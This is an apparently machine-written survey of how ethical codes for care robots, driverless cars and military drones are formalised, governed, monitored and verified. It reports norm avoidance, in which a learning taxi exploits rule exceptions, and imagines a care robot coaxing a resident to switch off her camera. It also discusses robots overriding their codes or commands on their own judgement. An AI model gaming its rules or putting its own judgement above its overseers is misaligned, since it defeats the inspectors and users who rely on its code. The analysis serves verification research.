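ALMI's two rules conflict. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The alarm rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. SLEEC-TK, another tool, finds this conflict by using a model checker to compare the rules in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so the robot can call between 12:01 and 12:03.

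This removes the conflict, but a user who refuses help is then protected from an unwanted call for only one minute, even when there is no fire. After that, the rules neither require nor forbid a call. The group might prefer to keep the four minutes and let a smoke alarm lift the ban. People have to decide how much a refusal should count, because the tool can only find the conflict.

LEGOS-SLEEC also finds the fall rule too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids a call for someone who has fallen and passed out. The repaired rule requires assent only if the person is responsive. ALMI therefore needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

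Such faults are common. In a study by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped to find 40 issues in them, about one for every six rules. In a later trial, all four practitioners resolved faults faster with an improved version of the tool, but four people are too few to show much about how others would do.

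### A fall while the camera is off

The care robot's three promises might look like this as SLEEC rules, for a resident whose prescription allows one painkiller every six hours:

- `when FallDetected then CallForHelp within 1 minute`
- `when CameraOffRequest then CameraOff within 5 seconds`
- `when DoseGiven then not DoseGiven within 6 hours`

Writing the rules out exposes some gaps. The advertisement gave no time limit for the camera, so the five seconds are new. The camera rule would let the robot turn the camera back on ten seconds later, which is surely not what the resident wanted. The company could fix this by adding that the camera must stay off until she asks for it again. The medicine rule would catch the double dose on the night the clocks go back, as long as the robot measures the six hours by elapsed time and not by the clock. The company would need a further rule if the prescription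 also set a daily maximum.

Suppose the resident turns the camera off at nine in the evening to undress and falls at ten. If the robot recognises falls only by camera, the event `FallDetected` never happens, so nothing triggers the fall rule. The robot follows all three rules while she lies on the floor all night, so a search for conflicts between them would not reveal the problem.

The company can expose the problem in two ways. It can describe the outcome it wants to prevent (someone lies on the floor for more than a minute and the robot doesn't call) and check whether the rules are enough to prevent it. Or it can make the fall itself the trigger instead of the detector's signal, and specify that the robot can see falls only with its camera on. The tool would then report a situational conflict, because the fall rule requires a call that the robot can make only by breaking the camera rule.

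*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar clash in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. If a patient's consent changes while the system is tracking her outdoors, the controller gets stuck, because continuing violates the new consent and stopping defeats the purpose of monitoring her.

The care robot's company could add a sensor that detects falls without a camera, such as a pressure mat. It could make an exception to the fall rule and have the robot warn the resident whenever she turns the camera off. Or it could keep the camera on and withdraw its privacy promise. The warning would cost the company little and leaves the choice to the resident, but she has to remember it.

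### Logics of duty and time

Tools like these rely on logic, and two kinds are especially useful for codes. *Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds an operator O, for "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. The camera rule becomes:

cameraOffRequested → O ¬record

This means that if the resident has asked for the camera to be off, the robot is obliged not to record. The other two notions follow from O. An action is forbidden if the robot is obliged not to do it, and permitted otherwise.

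Deontic logic separates what the robot ought to do from what it does, so a robot can have an obligation to call for help and fail to call without contradiction. The company can therefore write rules for what should happen after a breach. For example, a robot that has missed the one-minute limit must call at once and tell the family about the delay. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, call this kind of logic highly expressive but object that it only classifies actions as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. They would rather measure how far a machine departs from a norm.

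*Temporal logic* describes how things unfold over time. Its main operators are □, for "always", and ◇, for "eventually". The fall rule becomes:

□(fall → ◇call)

At every moment, if there is a fall, then there is a call at that moment or later. A call a week after the fall would satisfy this formula, and nobody could prove from a log that the robot had broken the rule, because the call might still come. With a limit of sixty seconds on "eventually", a log of the minute after the fall is enough to prove a breach. This is a good reason to look for a time limit in any promise that a machine *will* do something. A promise that it will *never* do something needs no limit, because a single violation, such as giving one extra tablet, breaks it. Temporal logic also has an "until" operator, which the company could use to require that the camera stay off until the resident asks for it again.

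### Road rules for machines

Traffic law is a natural place to try this, because people have already written the code and tested it on millions of drivers. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) formalised three rules for road junctions from the UK Highway Code. They wanted a digital version that described how a driverless car should behave while changing the existing text as little as possible.

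*A Double Level Model Checking Approach* is named for its two separate checks. The first models the system as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and uses the model checker UPPAAL to compare this design with the rules. The second applies a different model checker to the driving agent, written as a program. The two checks catch different mistakes, since a programmer can introduce errors when implementing a good design.

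Rule 171 shows what formalising a road rule involves. It requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and an unbroken white line across the road. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates this and other junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can run. In the translation, a car approaching the sign has to stop, and once it has stopped, it checks with the system whether it has permission to enter the junction. The word "can" in these rules always means "has permission to", whereas in everyday English it could also mean that the car is able to enter, with or without permission.

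Temporal logic can state that a car must stop before it enters a junction, but it has no built-in way to describe where the car is. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) criticises the few earlier formalisations for capturing the timing of road rules but leaving out space, which it includes by extending a logic of lanes and positions. This helps to express the rule that a car must stop behind the line. But the Highway Code also tells drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic, and a logic of positions does not settle how large a gap is safe.

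### Vague words

One way to handle vague words is *fuzzy logic*, developed by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh in the 1960s, which lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the care robot must not mention the resident's medicine aloud when a visitor is near. The company might set the degree of nearness at 1 for a visitor within one metre and 0 for a visitor more than six metres away, with an even fall in between. A visitor three metres away then has a degree of 0.6. If the robot must not mention the medicine whenever the degree is at least 0.6, an inspector can check the rule by measuring the visitor's distance.

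With a single vague word and a fixed threshold, this is a roundabout way to write "within three metres". Fuzzy logic is more useful when a judgement depends on several things at once. Assadi and Inverardi apply it to the curtain rule. The user scores clothes by how dressed they make her feel, for example 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and 1 for a dress, and sets a threshold of 0.8. She counts as dressed in a top and trousers, which add up to 0.9, but not in one sock and a hat, which add up to 0.23.

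The robot estimates the user's distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each fuzzy rule links a combination of these to low, medium or high distress, scored as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The robot averages the scores, giving more weight to rules whose conditions better fit the user's readings. In the example, the result is 0.635, above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

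The numbers make the rule checkable, but they also need validation. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi count a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and only a rate above 180 as high. These look like figures for exercise, since 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of 180, the maximum heart rate at 40 by the common estimate of 220 minus age. A robot that applied the rule perfectly would rate a pulse of 150 as medium even in a woman sitting in a chair, although most nurses would be alarmed.

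Fuzzy rules can have the same structural faults as SLEEC rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) translates fuzzy ethical rules into a kind of network called a Petri net to search for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. Some contradictions appear only when rules are chained together. For instance, two rules may together imply that the robot should call a nurse while a third implies that it shouldn't.

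### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a short, readable code that went wrong in their own work. The code was for a smart home that could turn on the lights and try to evacuate people. The developers meant the house to do both if there was a fire and it was dark.

The house follows the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Roughly, the principle allows an action with a bad side effect if the good outweighs it, but it never allows something bad as a means to something good.

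The developers gave the house some common-sense facts about causes. People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. They leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house. The developers assigned a utility of +10 to people being safe and -1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is that people leave. The printed example lists no other utilities, so the table below treats them as 0.

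The right-hand column shows a repair that Dennis and Fisher now favour. It treats electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on and moves the -1 to that consequence.

| Condition for a permissible plan | Lights and evacuation, as printed | With the -1 moved to electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself does not have negative utility | Met (0) | Met (0) |
| 2. No intended consequence has negative utility | Not met: the lights are on (-1) | Met |
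| 3. Some intended consequence has positive utility | Not met: people leave (0), lights are on (-1) | Not met: both are 0 |
| 4. Nothing negative is a means to something positive | Not met: the lights help people to reach safety | Met |
| 5. The total utility is positive | Met (+9) | Met (+9) |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4. The house's test for a cause is whether the outcome would still happen without it. Without the lights, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and because they have a utility of -1, the plan is impermissible.

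The plan is impermissible despite its total of +9, because a plan has to meet all five conditions and the total matters only for the last. The house would still have refused if the developers had set the value of people's safety at a million. Doing nothing is also impermissible, because its total is 0 and condition 5 requires a total above 0. Attempting an evacuation in the dark also totals 0, since nobody can find the door, and only turning on the lights totals -1. As printed, the conditions rule out everything the house could do.

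The plan also fails condition 2, for a simpler reason. The lights being on is an intended consequence with negative utility, so the plan would fail even without considering means and ends. It fails condition 3 as well, because the example doesn't list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation. Moving the -1 fixes condition 4 and condition 2 as worded, but not condition 3, so the developers would also have to add safety to the intended consequences. Even then, the plan would fail the formula printed for condition 2, which is stricter than the wording. The formula requires every intended consequence to have a utility above 0, and the lights would not meet that requirement. The printed example is a simplified version of the developers' model, and the full version may not share these extra faults.

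### Why approval is not validation

Some researchers hope to avoid such failures by asking stakeholders, the people a machine affects, to review and approve its values. They argue that if the machine's program applies those values directly, it is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample.

A householder would probably have approved every part of the machine's code. Lights use electricity, safety is worth far more, and it sounds right that a machine should never do something bad as a means to something good. The problem appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together. The developers missed it, and they and their co-authors could not at first agree on how to fix it, so it seems unfair to expect the householder to do better.

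People are much better at judging what a machine does in a particular situation. Dennis and Fisher therefore suggest checking a code against scenarios in which the right action is clear. For the smart home, the requirement is that it always evacuates people from a fire, day or night, whatever else is going on. A householder can approve that without knowing about double effect. The care robot's company could likewise ask residents: "If you turn the camera off at nine and fall at ten, the robot will do nothing until your son arrives in the morning. Is that all right?" Many people who had approved the three rules would say no.

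This works only for scenarios that somebody thinks of. The group that wrote ALMI's rules might never have asked about an unconscious person. LEGOS-SLEEC can help by describing a situation in which the rules fail, and the stakeholders can then decide what the robot should have done.

### When a machine should break its code

Even a carefully validated code will sometimes require the wrong action. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. So people might want a robot to break its code when following it would be a mistake.

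In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider when a machine should refuse a command, which they distinguish from breaking a norm. Norms rest on values or reasons, and someone monitors and punishes violations, while a user doesn't have to justify a command and has few ways to punish a machine that ignores it. When a user tells a robot to do something its code forbids, the robot has to either refuse the command or break a norm.

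Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. A robot guide dog, for example, should not step into the road on command if a driver is running a red light. But machines also make mistakes, so people should be able to overrule some refusals. They would let a user overrule a refusal based on danger to herself, or on ethics, social norms or the law. She could overrule a refusal based on efficiency or damage to the machine only in an emergency. She could never overrule a refusal based on danger to her surroundings, including other people, or on the task being impossible. To overrule the machine on a norm, she must understand that she is making it violate the norm and accept liability for the violation.

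They are not entirely consistent about danger to the user. They put the guide dog among the cases of serious harm in which the user should have no choice, but their summary lets users overrule refusals that protect only themselves. If the resident is in pain and demands a second tablet from the care robot, the danger is only to her, so according to the summary she could insist. But the company promised that the robot would never give medicine beyond the prescription. If she is confused, she may also be unable to understand the risk or accept liability for it.

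The company could have written "unless the resident insists" into the medicine rule. The robot would then follow its code when it gave her the tablet, and customers could see before buying that the promise was weaker. It would be reasonable to write most foreseeable exceptions into a code. The Highway Code, for example, forbids drivers to cross a solid white line next to their lane but makes an exception for passing a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. A driverless car with that exception in its code can pass a parked van without breaking a rule.

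Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that the most important norms are too vague for a complete list, which suggests there will always be cases nobody foresaw. To handle these, the company could let the robot depart from its code whenever the robot judges this to be best. This might prevent some harm, but it would make the code nearly useless to an inspector, because the company could defend any breach as the robot's judgement.

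A narrower permission would let the robot depart from its code only when an authorised person overrules it, and would require it to record who overruled it and why it had objected. Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine to justify every refusal, with a safety analysis if the reason is safety, and to check the user's authority before complying. An inspector could then search the log for unauthorised departures.

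When there is nobody to ask, the company has to decide in advance which mistake it would rather the robot made. For the dispenser, a strict rule is easy to defend, since refusing a tablet the resident should have had means a night of pain, while giving one she shouldn't have had could kill her. For falls, an unnecessary call means a neighbour loses some sleep, so the robot should call when in doubt.

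## Components that hold a robot to its code while it acts

Once the company has settled on its rules, some part of the care robot's program has to apply them. Researchers who build robots with a code have usually preferred a *governor*, a separate component that examines the actions the rest of the program proposes and blocks or ranks them before the robot carries them out. If the programmers instead spread the rules through the program, with a line about privacy in the camera software and another about doses in the scheduler, an inspector would have to read the whole program to find them, and any update might remove one by accident.

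In the care robot, a governor could sit between the scheduler and the dispenser's motor. On the night the clocks go back, the scheduler sends a command for a second painkiller. The governor looks up the last dose, finds that it was only an hour ago and blocks the command. The resident doesn't get the second tablet, although the fault remains in the scheduler.

Vanderelst and Winfield give engineering reasons for using a separate component in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). The component can act as a fail-safe because it checks behaviour just before the robot executes it. Engineers can also examine it, and even formally verify it, without doing the same for the rest of the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental machinery as any other decisions.

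The separation helps only if every command goes through the governor. If a maintenance routine can start the dispenser's motor directly, a proof about the governor doesn't cover the tablets the routine releases.

### A veto on weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early governor for armed military robots and named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that move the robot or fire its weapons.

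The governor receives the controller's proposed action, along with data from the sensors and the mission orders. It turns the data into logical statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility, and compares these with a stored list of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Others are obligations from the rules of engagement. The governor lets the robot fire only if:

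1. the robot has identified the target with enough certainty;
2. no prohibition applies;
3. at least one obligation requires the attack;
4. some choice of weapon and aim keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance.

Otherwise it suppresses the attack. If a prohibition was the reason, it also reports which one to the robot's planning software and the human operator.

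Arkin and colleagues tested this in a simulator. They set a drone's controller to attack any enemy it identified, and the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor suppressed the attack because one prohibition protected cultural landmarks and the cemetery counted as a landmark.

The simulation shows that the logic works when it has the right facts. In a real war, the drone would have to recognise a cemetery from the air and tell soldiers from other mourners. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, but concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. If a drone mistook villagers in an open field for soldiers, there might be no prohibition to stop it from attacking them.

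They also designed an "ethical adaptor" for use after things have gone wrong. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast and adds to a number called guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor switches off the more destructive weapons first, and at a set maximum it switches off all of them until people have reviewed the mission.

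In one simulated mission, the drone predicts that bombing a target will harm no civilians, but the strike kills two and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 points, with the maximum set at 100. The 2 is for the deaths, the 50 for underestimating them and the 25 for underestimating the damage to the building. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, but with these weights, a civilian death the robot had correctly predicted would add less than one point.

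The general idea would suit the care robot quite well. After one wrong dose, it could lock its dispenser until somebody had inspected it.

A veto is enough for a weapon because the weapon can always hold fire, which Arkin's governor treats as the safe option. But a care robot breaks its rule about falls if it does nothing while the resident lies on the floor, and a governor that can only block actions can't make it respond.

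### Simulating what happens next

A *consequence engine* is a governor that simulates the outcome of each possible action before the robot chooses one. Winfield, Blum and Liu presented one in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014). It starts from the current positions of the robot and anyone nearby, runs each possible next action in an internal simulator, and scores the predicted outcome for everyone involved. The engine only rules out actions that score badly, and the robot's controller picks from the rest by its usual criteria, such as the distance to its goal. Winfield writes on Robohub, a robotics news site, that the engine simulates about 30 actions every half second.

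Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out the scoring with a simple example. A person is walking towards a hole, and a robot nearby normally avoids bumping into people. For the person and for the robot, the engine gives a score of 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Suppose that the robot has three options:

| Robot's action | Person's outcome | Robot's outcome |
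|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards its goal | Falls into the hole (10) | Safe (0) |
| Stand still | Falls into the hole (10) | Safe (0) |
| Step into the person's path | Collision (4) | Collision (4) |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe by default. Otherwise, it outputs the action or actions with the least bad outcome for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10 and 4, so the robot takes the action scored 4 and steps into her path. This breaks its ordinary rule against collisions, but a bump is better for her than a fall.

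If the person is standing well away from the hole, her score is 0 for every action and the robot protects itself. Read literally, the rule has the same result when she will fall whatever the robot does, since three scores of 10 are also equal. That is reasonable if the robot can't help her, but the engine compares only the actions it has simulated, which don't include shouting a warning.

With one person, only the order of the scores matters, so a collision could just as well score 9 instead of 4. The sizes also matter when there are several people, because the version that Dennis and colleagues programmed adds up the scores of all the humans. With these numbers, three collisions (12) would be worse than one fall (10). An engineer who picked 4 and 10 with a single person in mind would have decided, perhaps without noticing, how many collisions are as bad as one fall.

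Winfield and colleagues tested their engine on an e-puck, a small, simple robot. Other e-pucks played the humans. They headed for the hole but turned aside from obstacles, so the robot could save one by getting in its way. The robot never fell into the hole itself, and it diverted a single "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues explain that the result depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

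On his blog, Winfield (2014) describes a run in which the robot switched back and forth so much that it saved neither. The engine probably changed its decisions too readily. It makes a new decision every half second, and a small change in the predictions can send the robot back the way it came.

The e-pucks' program scored each action instead of running the if-then rule as written, and took the action with the highest score. The score was a weighted sum of four things: how close the action brought the robot to its goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the "humans" and how close it brought the robot to them. Suitable weights can put human safety first, as the rule does, and Dennis and colleagues report that Winfield's team chose the weights to do this. An inspector would still have to work out from the weights whether a very attractive goal could outweigh a slight danger to a person.

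Winfield calls the result a "minimally ethical robot" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he adds that the robot must follow the harm-minimising rules its programmers wrote and cannot justify its choices afterwards. He still counts it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification because it models and evaluates the consequences of its actions.

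### An ethical layer for humanoids

Vanderelst and Winfield built a similar component, which they call an ethical layer, for NAO humanoid robots. One NAO had the layer and another played the human. The two robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small tables, A and B. For each experiment, the researchers declared one table dangerous.

About once a second, the layer goes through the following steps:

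1. The robot infers which table the human is heading for from the direction of its gaze.
2. It lists its own options: going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points on the human's predicted path. It drops any that it could not reach before the human does.
3. The layer predicts where both of them would end up under each option. It assumes that the human walks in a straight line, stops within half a metre of the robot and wants its orders followed.
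4. It gives each option a single score, designed to follow Asimov's three laws, and imposes the best option if it beats the next best by at least 0.2. This margin prevents needless switching between options that are almost equally good.

The researchers ran the same program in four experiments. Each time, the robot's starting goal was table B.

| Dangerous table | What the human does | Order to the robot | What the robot does |
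|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stands still | None | Turns away from B and goes to A |
| B | Stands still | Go to B | Goes to B |
| A | Walks towards A | None | Stops the human, then continues to B |
| A | Walks towards A | Go to B | Stops the human, then goes to B |

The robot protected itself when nobody else was at risk, obeyed an order that put it in danger, and disobeyed for as long as it took to stop the human. To stop the human, it had to go closer to the dangerous table than the human did.

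These conditions favoured the robot. The "human" walked at about 3 centimetres a second and the robot at about 8, so the robot had plenty of time to get in front. Real people walk at more than a metre a second, and would probably walk around a small robot in their way.

The scoring formula can also rank an option that harms the human above a harmless one that disobeys an order, a problem the experiments could not reveal. The layer gives the human a safety level of 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is the final distance from the danger, apparently in metres. A level of 0.75 or less counts as harm, which means ending up within about 36 centimetres of the danger. The score of a harmful option is the human's safety level, so it can be as high as 0.75. The score of any other option depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys its orders, and it can be no higher than 0.25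 if the option disobeys an order.

If obeying an order would let the human stop 30 centimetres from the danger, the safety level would be about 0.62, which the layer counts as harm. But 0.62 is more than 0.25, so the robot would obey the order and let the human come to harm, violating Asimov's first law. In the two experiments where the human moved, the human headed for the dangerous table itself, where the predicted safety level is only about 0.08. The robot could therefore succeed in all four experiments even if the formula does not always put the laws in the right order.

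### Rules that make the robot act

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies written rules more directly, running SLEEC rules, including their "unless" clauses, alongside a robot. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions the rules mention, so that a reading of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". An enforcer then evaluates all the rules and outputs the robot's current obligations. An executor translates each obligation into tasks for the robot's own software, which performs them before anything it had already planned.

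The enforcer can do more than veto actions, because it can make an idle robot act, as the care robot's fall rule requires. The rules are in a separate file, so the company can edit them without changing the rest of the program.

The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she can't eat yet. If her glucose is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The system gave the expected result in all 750. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for almost anything a care robot does.

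The time to evaluate a set of rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. With around 300 clauses, far more than the nine rules contain, evaluation still took less than about 300 milliseconds. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot called ARI, though this prototype does not yet handle time limits.

The perfect score shows that the system applies its rules correctly when it is given the conditions. The researchers supplied those conditions, so no robot had to recognise that a patient was tired or in pain. Because the expected answers also came from the rules, a badly designed rule would pass too.

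The rule for training sessions may be one. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If she did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
- If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

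In this version of SLEEC rules, an exception applies only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions also hold. Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then hurts her back. The first exception requires her to have done fewer repetitions than expected, so none of the exceptions applies, and the robot shows her the next exercise.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who merely lacked motivation. They say the rest of the robot's program should deal with severe physical problems. That could work, but an inspector checking whether the robot gets help for an injured patient would then have to look outside the component, which was supposed to make that unnecessary.

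### Supervising a robot that learns

Some robots learn what to do by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A *normative supervisor* adds a code to this process. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) defines it as an external module that reasons formally about norms and masks forbidden actions so that the learner cannot choose them, punishes the learner for violations, or does both. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had earlier tried the idea on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The 2026 module can also explain its guidance, which would help an inspector find out why the robot did not take an action.

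Masking works much like Arkin's veto and has a similar weakness. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that a supervisor of this kind may permit an action that is legal now but makes a violation unavoidable later. For example, a driverless taxi might legally turn into a street where every way out breaks a rule. If the taxi has learned only about rewards, it will also have no good basis for choosing the least bad one.

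Alcaraz prefers to punish violations during training. In his system, models of stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on a city road, and a taxi stops there next to a half-empty car park. The company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is exempt because it is a taxi, but the police model's argument that there is parking nearby defeats it. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi receives a penalty of -1.

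The taxi learns two separate estimates for each action, one for the reward it will eventually bring and one for the violations. When it chooses, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the most rewarding of those. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi wants to pick up a nearby customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
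| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The robot drives to the car park at 50 km/h. No reward, however large, would make it stop on the road. A single combined score could not guarantee this, because a large enough reward might outweigh the penalty for stopping.

Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi for two million steps on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi then scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In a variant where it lost no points for time before it picked up a passenger, it reached the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation. It unexpectedly waited until evening to collect its passenger, because an exception allowed it to exceed the speed limit in the evening with a passenger on board.

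Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it. It is a problem for anyone who checks robots, because the taxi keeps every rule and a monitor detects no violation. Suppose the care robot's fall rule had an exception for when the camera is off, and its training rewarded it for avoiding unnecessary calls. The robot might learn to suggest to the resident, several times a day, that she would be more comfortable with the camera off, because the exception would then apply.

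After training, the company can remove the stakeholder models from Alcaraz's system, which keeps the stakeholders' private information out of the robot. Investigators could reconnect the models after an accident, but without them, nothing in the working robot compares its actions with the code. A company that wanted its robot to consider later consequences and also have each action checked before taking it could train the robot with penalties and leave a masking supervisor in place afterwards.

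### What a monitor can catch in time

A *runtime monitor* watches a machine in operation and reports or stops violations. How much it can do depends on the form of the rule. If the robot must never do something, the monitor can detect a breach the moment it happens. That is enough for the camera, because if it starts recording after the resident has asked for it to be off, the monitor can cut its power and she loses only a fraction of a second of privacy. The dispenser needs a check before its motor turns, because nobody can take back a tablet that the resident has swallowed.

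Rules that require the robot to do something eventually are harder to monitor and enforce. As the temporal-logic version of the fall rule showed, no log can prove a breach if the rule has no time limit. The monitor can report that the robot has called for help, but never that it has failed to. An enforcer doesn't solve the problem, because the rule never sets a point at which it should step in.

A deadline gives the enforcer a set time to step in if the robot hasn't met an obligation. The rule format of De Sanctis and colleagues lets an obligation have both a deadline and a fallback. For example, at mealtimes the robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert the nurse. If the care robot must place a call within a minute of a fall, its enforcer could give the calling software 45 seconds and then place the call itself through a separate line, leaving 15 seconds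 before the deadline.

None of this helps if the robot doesn't notice the fall. A monitor that relies on the same detector as the rest of the robot will miss the same falls, so it helps to give the monitor its own sensor. A governor that predicts consequences also needs a model of the people around it. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this to be the hardest part to build, but they think the model only has to be as complex as the robot and its job. For a robot that keeps people out of holes, a model in which people walk in straight lines may be enough. The care robot needs a more complex model. If its governor refuses a resident a second painkiller and simulates only the next few seconds, it will predict that she is safe in her chair and miss that she gets up ten minutes later to look for the old packet in the bathroom cabinet.

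Someone also has to set the priorities before the robot starts work. Dennis and colleagues give their engine a list that ranks humans above robots. The engine finds the actions that are best for the humans, then picks from these the ones that are best for the robot. The list does not help the engine choose between two humans, because it treats them as one group. If two residents of a care home are about to fall, the robot can reach only one, and nobody has written a rule for that case, its choice may depend on which resident moved first.

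## Proving that a governor keeps its code

Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid passed all four of its experiments, although its scoring formula can rank an option that harms a person above a harmless one that disobeys an order. The fault appears only at certain distances, which none of the experiments produced. But a governor usually decides from a few facts, such as who would be in danger under each option, so a computer can often check every combination of them.

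### An agent program and its possible runs

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, who have done much of the work on proving governors correct, write them as *agent programs*. An agent program stores *beliefs*, which are statements about the world and may be incomplete or false; *goals*, which are statements it should make true; and *plans*, which list what to do in which circumstances. These terms come from a philosophical account of human reasoning, but a belief here is only an entry in a table.

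In a simplified notation, the care robot might have two plans for a fall:

- `+fall : {B phone_works} ← call_daughter`
- `+fall : {not B phone_works, B alarm_works} ← signal_alarm_centre`

The trigger, `+fall`, is a new belief that the resident has fallen. The guard, in braces, gives the conditions for using the plan, where B means "the program believes". The body, after the arrow, is the action. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, picks a plan whose trigger and guard fit, and carries out the next step.

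The engineer then writes the property she wants to prove in temporal logic, with B added:

□(B fall → ◇B help_called)

Whenever the program believes that someone has fallen, it must believe, then or later, that it has called for help. Plain temporal logic doesn't measure elapsed time, so checking the sixty-second limit would need another tool, such as the timed automata that Alves and colleagues used for road junctions.

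*AJPF* (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for agent programs. It builds on Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on special software that can return to an earlier point in a run and continue differently. Each time the agent program takes in outside information, AJPF supplies one possible input and lets the program continue until it finishes or reaches a state the search has already covered. AJPF then goes back to the last point where it supplied an input and tries a different one. If any run breaks the property being checked, the engineer gets that run as a counterexample.

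In the example, the phone and the alarm link can each work or fail, so there are four cases after a fall. The robot gets help in three of them. If both have failed, neither guard holds and the robot does nothing. Testers who tried each failure separately would miss this. The company could fix it with a third plan, such as sounding a siren for the neighbours.

Many model checkers search a simplified description of a program, and an engineer has to write that description and may get it wrong. AJPF can run the agent program itself, which Dennis and colleagues value because the result then applies to the program that people will use.

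### A robot, two people and a hole

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF on Winfield's consequence engine, which had steered a small e-puck robot into the path of other robots heading for a hole. AJPF couldn't check the original Python program, so they wrote a new version in less than a week.

They also needed a world with a finite number of states, so they used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can't reach its goal in a single move.

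AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human. The researchers then proved a weaker property. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls. This holds for both H1 and H2.

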